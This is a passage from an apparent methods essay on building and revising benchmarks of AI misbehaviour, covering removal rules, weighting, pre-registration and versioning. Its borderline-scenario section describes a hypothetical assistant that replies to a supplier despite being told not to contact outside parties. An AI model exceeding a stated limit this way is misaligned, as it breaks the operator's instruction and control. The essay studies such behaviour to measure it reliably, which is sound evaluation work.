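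A threshold is harder to check. Suppose the near-copies in the example suite differ slightly in wording, and a similarity threshold determines how many count as separate scenarios. A looks worse if more than ten remain, and B looks worse if fewer do. Nothing about the scenarios shows that the threshold should be 0.90 rather than 0.92. An evaluator who has seen the results can therefore pick the value that gives the expected answer and sincerely believe it is the natural choice.

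Fixing real faults can still bias the results if the evaluator looks for them only where a result is surprising, as in the one-sided audits of failures. A repair is more convincing if the evaluator checked the whole suite for the same fault and would have fixed it even if doing so had moved the score the other way.

Some revisions fall between a repair and a choice of threshold. Dropping METR's public tasks would be a repair if Opus 4.6 had learned their solutions in training. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of them, and METR notes that the model does well on this type of task generally. Without evidence of a fault, leaving the tasks out is a judgement about which tasks to trust, and it changes this model's result by almost five hours.

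## Procedures that limit the bias

Most removals involve judgement, as with METR's public tasks. But an evaluator can make that judgement before seeing the results it affects, and can show readers how much the results depend on it. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Bias it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the target quantity | Dropping scenarios that the claim depends on | The result supports fewer claims |
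| 2. Write the removal rules and their order | Picking the rule that gives the expected answer | A poor rule stays in force until the next version |
| 3. Select scenarios with models or runs that nobody will report | Selecting for or against a reported model | Extra runs |
| 4. Keep a random share of the scenarios the rules would drop, with higher weights | Shifted levels, and missing what new models do there | Wider confidence intervals |
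| 5. Measure on fresh runs | Luck carried over from the selection | Extra runs |
| 6. Log every change and report results with and without it | Post-hoc revision | Staff time and a less tidy headline |

### The target and the rules

"Misbehaviour rate" is too vague to be a target quantity because it doesn't specify whether the near-copies in the example suite count as 20 scenarios or as one, and that choice determines which model looks worse. A designer who makes the choice before running the models can't know which model it will favour.

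The designer should also write down which results would change the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, makes this a minimum requirement.

Each reason for removal needs its own rule, because each depends on different evidence. For the example suite, the rules might be:

- *Defects.* Two reviewers who haven't seen any results judge whether the scoring could misclassify a response, and a third settles disagreements. The designer repairs the scenario if possible and otherwise removes it.
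- *Redundancy.* Two scenarios are copies if their text similarity is at least 0.90 and their Q3 is at least 0.3. One of them takes the weight that the target quantity gives the group. Minimal pairs are exempt.
- *Low informativeness.* A scenario is quiet if none of eight reference models misbehaves in it in five runs each. The evaluator then runs a random quarter of the quiet scenarios.

The thresholds are only illustrations, but the order of the checks matters. A broken scorer can produce a column of zeros, so a designer who looked for quiet scenarios first would mistake broken ones for quiet ones. The check for copies should also come before the check for informativeness, because copies affect any measure that uses total scores.

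Suppose the informativeness rule instead drops scenarios with negative discrimination. In the full suite, A has the higher total (30 against 20), so the rule drops the 20 varied scenarios in which only B misbehaves, and B's rate falls to zero. If the designer merges the copies first, B has the higher total (20 against 11), so the rule drops the 11 scenarios in which only A misbehaves, and A's rate falls to zero. Nobody should apply this rule with only two models, but the example shows why the written rule has to specify whether merging or dropping comes first.

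### Selecting on some data and reporting the rest

An evaluator can select scenarios on one part of the data and report results from another. How to divide the data depends on what the evaluator is choosing.

Evaluators can choose a threshold using some of the scenarios and report the result on the rest. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, suggests using a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. The guide gives this advice for prompts and settings, but it suits thresholds too. The reported result is less precise with fewer scenarios. For example, using 25 instead of 100 doubles the standard error of a 30% rate, from 4.6 percentage points to 9.2. All copies of a scenario have to go in the same group, or the groups won't be independent.

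An evaluator choosing individual scenarios has to divide the runs rather than the scenarios, because results on one half of the scenarios don't show which ones in the other half to keep. Neufeld and colleagues explain that a single yes-or-no result, unlike a count from several trials, can't be split into independent parts. An evaluator with only one run per scenario therefore needs fresh runs.

In the five-run example, a model misbehaves 10% of the time in each of 100 scenarios, and the evaluator keeps only the scenarios where it misbehaved at least once.

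| Method | Scenarios kept | Extra runs | Expected rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the runs used for selection | 41 | 0 | 24.4% | 1.5 points |
| Select on two runs, report the other three | 19 | 0 | 10% | 4.0 points |
| Correct the original runs for the selection | 41 | 0 | about 10% | 3.0 points |
| Select on five runs, report five fresh ones | 41 | 205 | 10% | 2.1 points |
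| Keep everything | 100 | 0 | 10% | 1.3 points |

The biased result looks more precise than every valid result except the full suite's. Selecting scenarios on two runs and reporting the other three requires no extra runs, but the reported rate is then based on only 57 runs.

The correction in the third row is a simple case of *inference conditional on selection*. Every kept scenario has at least one case of misbehaviour, so the evaluator compares the observed counts with the counts expected under that condition. Solving p / (1 − (1 − p)⁵) = 24.4% gives a misbehaviour rate p of 10%.

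Neufeld and colleagues describe a general recipe that covers both the correction and data splitting:

1. Form a selection set and an inference set, which may overlap or even be identical.
2. Choose what to estimate using the selection set.
3. Estimate it on the inference set, conditional on having chosen it.

If the two sets are independent, the third step needs no special method. If they are identical, the evaluator uses all the data twice but must work out how the selection distorts the results, and must do so again for every new selection rule. This is impossible when nobody recorded the choices, so splitting the data is better when someone has looked through transcripts and dropped scenarios by intuition.

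The correction can also leave very little information. If every kept scenario had exactly one case of misbehaviour, the observed rate would be 20% and the corrected estimate would be zero. Neufeld and colleagues report that in some problems the corrected intervals are infinitely wide on average. Adding random noise to the selection avoids this and gives narrower intervals than splitting, but the evaluator must still redo the calculation for each rule.

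Widening every interval to allow for the number of candidates is a weaker remedy. In one simulation, a single candidate was truly better than the rest. Intervals widened this way, with a nominal coverage of 90%, contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when chance had put the wrong candidate first. The lower figure is a concern for an evaluator who reports the most alarming of several test environments, because chance may have put that environment first.

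### Weighting scenarios kept at random

Selecting scenarios properly doesn't solve the problem that the kept ones may have a different average from the full suite. *Inverse-probability weighting* does. If each scenario i has a known chance π_i of staying in, and y_i is the model's result on it, the estimate for a suite of N scenarios is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the kept scenarios. A scenario with a one-in-four chance gets a weight of 4, to stand for itself and for three that the evaluator didn't run. Over many draws, each scenario counts once on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any model. But this works only if every scenario has some chance of staying in, because no weight can make up for a chance of zero.

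In the example suite, the designer can keep a random ten of the 40 quiet scenarios, one randomly chosen near-copy and all the varied scenarios.

| Group | Kept | Weight of each | Total weight | A's weighted cases | B's weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 of 40 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copies | 1 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Varied | 40 of 40 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 51 of 100 | | 100 | 30 | 20 |

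The 51 scenarios give exactly 30% for A and 20% for B, no matter which quiet scenarios and which near-copy are drawn, because each model behaves the same way on every scenario within each of those two groups.

A new model may behave differently in the quiet scenarios. Model C, for example, misbehaves in 25 of the 40. If a random ten of them stay in the suite, the evaluator would see C misbehave in about six, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is about four in a million. Each of the ten stands for four scenarios, so each case of misbehaviour adds four percentage points to C's estimated rate. Across random draws, the estimate averages 35%, which is C's rate on the full suite, with a standard error of 5.4 points.

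That is slightly worse than the 4.7 points from a plain random sample of 51 scenarios. The weighted design samples fewer of the quiet scenarios because earlier models all behaved well there, so it is less precise for a model that behaves badly in them.

Rarer misbehaviour is easier to miss. If a model misbehaves in four of the 40 quiet scenarios, there is a 30% chance that none of the four is among the ten. If a model behaves well in all ten, the 95% upper bound is misbehaviour in nine of the 40, which would add nine points to its overall rate. The evaluator should report this bound next to the rate. Relying on a single near-copy is riskier, because its result can move a model's rate by 20 points.

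### Adding predictions

*Augmented* inverse-probability weighting reduces this uncertainty by predicting every scenario's result and then using the random sample to correct the predictions:

estimate = (1/N) × [Σ p_i + Σ (y_i − p_i) / π_i]

Here p_i is the predicted result. The first sum covers all the scenarios, and the second covers only the kept ones. If the predictions are too low, the sampled results exceed them on average, and the second sum raises the estimate by the right amount.

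For model C, predictions based on A and B would be zero for all the quiet scenarios, so the estimate would depend entirely on the correction and the standard error would stay at 5.4 points. A better predictor that was right about 38 of the 40 quiet scenarios, with one error in each direction, would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. The estimate is exactly unbiased only if the predictor comes from other data.

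This method beat plain random sampling in both studies described earlier. For each new model, Zhang and colleagues fit a separate regression that predicts the model's result on a question from the reference models' results on that question. With 50 questions, the average error fell by 30.4% when the new models resembled the reference models but by only 12.6% when they were stronger. In the latter case, the method still beat random sampling on 18 of 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the reductions were 12.4% and 2.3%, respectively.

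On ImageNet, a large image recognition benchmark, the augmented method with 50 images had a lower average error than random sampling with 100. For models unlike the reference models, however, the larger random sample was better. The augmented method therefore makes sense when results from many similar models already exist. If an evaluator expects a model to behave differently from those, running more scenarios is a better use of the money.

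### Revising a rule openly

Some rules will turn out to be wrong, and evaluators need a way to change them without hiding the change. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a strict way to do this. The researchers put their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a file before collecting data. Software computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and checks it at every later update. If the researchers find a flaw in a criterion, they leave the file unchanged, and it remains the reference for the experiments run under it.

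A log should record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results, as NAAIMES recommends for any evaluation refined over several rounds. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation choices affect rankings, logged 147 amendments. Few readers will check that many, so it helps that the audit discloses amendments affecting a hypothesis at the point where they matter. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-writing system, capped the number of changes in advance and kept all failed attempts. It also ruled out using a dataset to improve the system and then presenting it as independent confirmation.

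The people who decide on a revision shouldn't know which model it helps. Removing model names from transcripts helps, but a model's style can still identify it. In the example suite, a reviewer can also see that merging the copies will help whichever model fails all of them. Deciding from the scenario texts and the records of how they were written is safer. When reviewers need transcripts, they should get a random mix of passes and failures so that they also find undeserved passes.

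The evaluator then runs earlier models on both versions, as METR did for some models, and publishes all the results. Suppose version 1.0 of the example suite is the 51-scenario design. The designer later learns that a language model generated the 20 near-copies from a single failure, and decides to count them as one scenario.

| Version | Weight of the near-copy | A's rate | B's rate | A minus B |
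|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 20 scenarios, 1 each | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| 1.0 | 20 | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| 2.0 | 1 | 13.6% | 24.7% | −11.1 points |

The reason for the change is good, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on either model's results. The table still includes a warning that the ranking depends entirely on this one decision. The new version is numbered 2.0 rather than 1.1 because NAAIMES recommends changing the first digit for a significant design change, the second for smaller adjustments, and the third for bug fixes.

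### One borderline scenario

In an invented scenario for a suite with the rules above, an assistant handles a company's accounts and is told not to contact outside parties. It finds an email from a supplier asking about an unpaid invoice, and it can reply. The eight reference models misbehaved once in 40 runs, so the scenario is barely informative. Its text similarity to another scenario is 0.89, just below the threshold.

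The reviewers apply the defect rule first. One considers the scoring sound, and another says that answering an email may not count as contacting someone. A third agrees with the second that the instruction is ambiguous. The designer adds "including replies" to the instruction and discards the old results, because the models responded to different wording. Rerunning the reference models takes 40 runs.

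The extra words raise the text similarity to 0.91, above the threshold. But Q3 is only 0.1, and the rule requires both measures to be high, so the scenario isn't a copy.

No reference model misbehaves in the new runs, so the scenario joins the quiet group and has a one-in-four chance of being kept. The draw selects it, and it gets a weight of 4. If it had not been selected, it would have stayed in the pool for the next version.

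Model B then misbehaves in two of five fresh runs, which adds 4 × 0.4, or 1.6 points, to its overall rate. Lowering the scenario's weight to 1 because it no longer seems quiet would bias B's rate downwards. The scenario also represents three others that nobody ran, and B might also have misbehaved in some of those. In the next version, the designer can run this scenario every time with a weight of 1 and sample the rest of the quiet group separately.

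### Registration in practice

*Pre-registration* means recording a dated plan, including the removal rules, before collecting the data. NAAIMES calls it best practice for AI evaluations. However, its guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how models tend to behave, where removal rules can bias the results most. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, AI research venues don't require pre-registration.

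Current reporting falls far short of this standard. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items they looked for, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Their reporting framework includes pre-registration of the design, but the cards leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, so a reader would need both the card and the registration to check a removal.

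### Objections

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses the problem of researchers who use language models to label data and adjust the prompt until they get the finding they want. It proposes that researchers register the whole procedure, with criteria for eligible models, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune the procedure to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. The method thus takes advantage of how often models change, which critics could cite as a reason that pre-registration is too rigid.

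They tested this with 11 configurations of prompts and settings on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and in the other, they had to identify which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In their own registered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

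Differences between models may explain little of the diary result. The threshold for a false effect was 53 out of 100 answers naming the second day, which coin flips would reach about 31% of the time. A new set of flips would therefore remove about 69% of the false effects, close to the observed 73%. Measuring again is still worthwhile because it removes most of the false effects.

The same approach would work for a removal rule. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. Thomas and colleagues' template has a field for exclusion rules, such as how to handle unreadable answers and when to abandon a model. An institute that has to test a particular model before its release can't wait for the next one, but it can register its rules before it gets access.

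Developers also withdraw old models, so nobody can rerun them on a new version of the benchmark. If the evaluator has saved each model's result for every scenario, scenarios can be removed without rerunning the models. Saved transcripts also allow scoring to be corrected without reruns. Only new or reworded scenarios require the old model. The evaluator could estimate the missing results from models that are still available, but this assumes that the revision affects all models alike. In the example suite, counting the near-copies once lowers A's rate by 16.4 points and raises B's by 4.7, so an adjustment based on A would move B's rate in the wrong direction. It is better to report the results as missing than to estimate them.

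The number of extra runs is a stronger objection. Running eight reference models five times on 100 scenarios takes 4,000 runs. The 51-scenario design then saves 245 runs per new model, so it reduces the total only from the seventeenth new model onwards, unless the reference results already exist. An evaluator who expects to test fewer models should use the full suite or a plain random sample, which needs no reference models. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritise. It would be sensible to start with written rules, saved results and a table of results with and without the removals, because these need almost no extra runs.

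Finally, developers could game published rules by training a model to behave well in the scenarios they expect an evaluator to keep. The evaluator can publish the rules but keep the scenarios secret, and draw a new random sample for each version. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards agency is beginning to test models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text.

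If the rules have to stay secret, the evaluator can publish a hash of them and reveal the text with the results. But an evaluator could publish hashes of ten different sets of rules under different names and reveal only the set that gave the best result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts giving the rules to a trusted third party as an alternative to public registration, which prevents this selective reporting if the third party also reports how many sets of rules it received.
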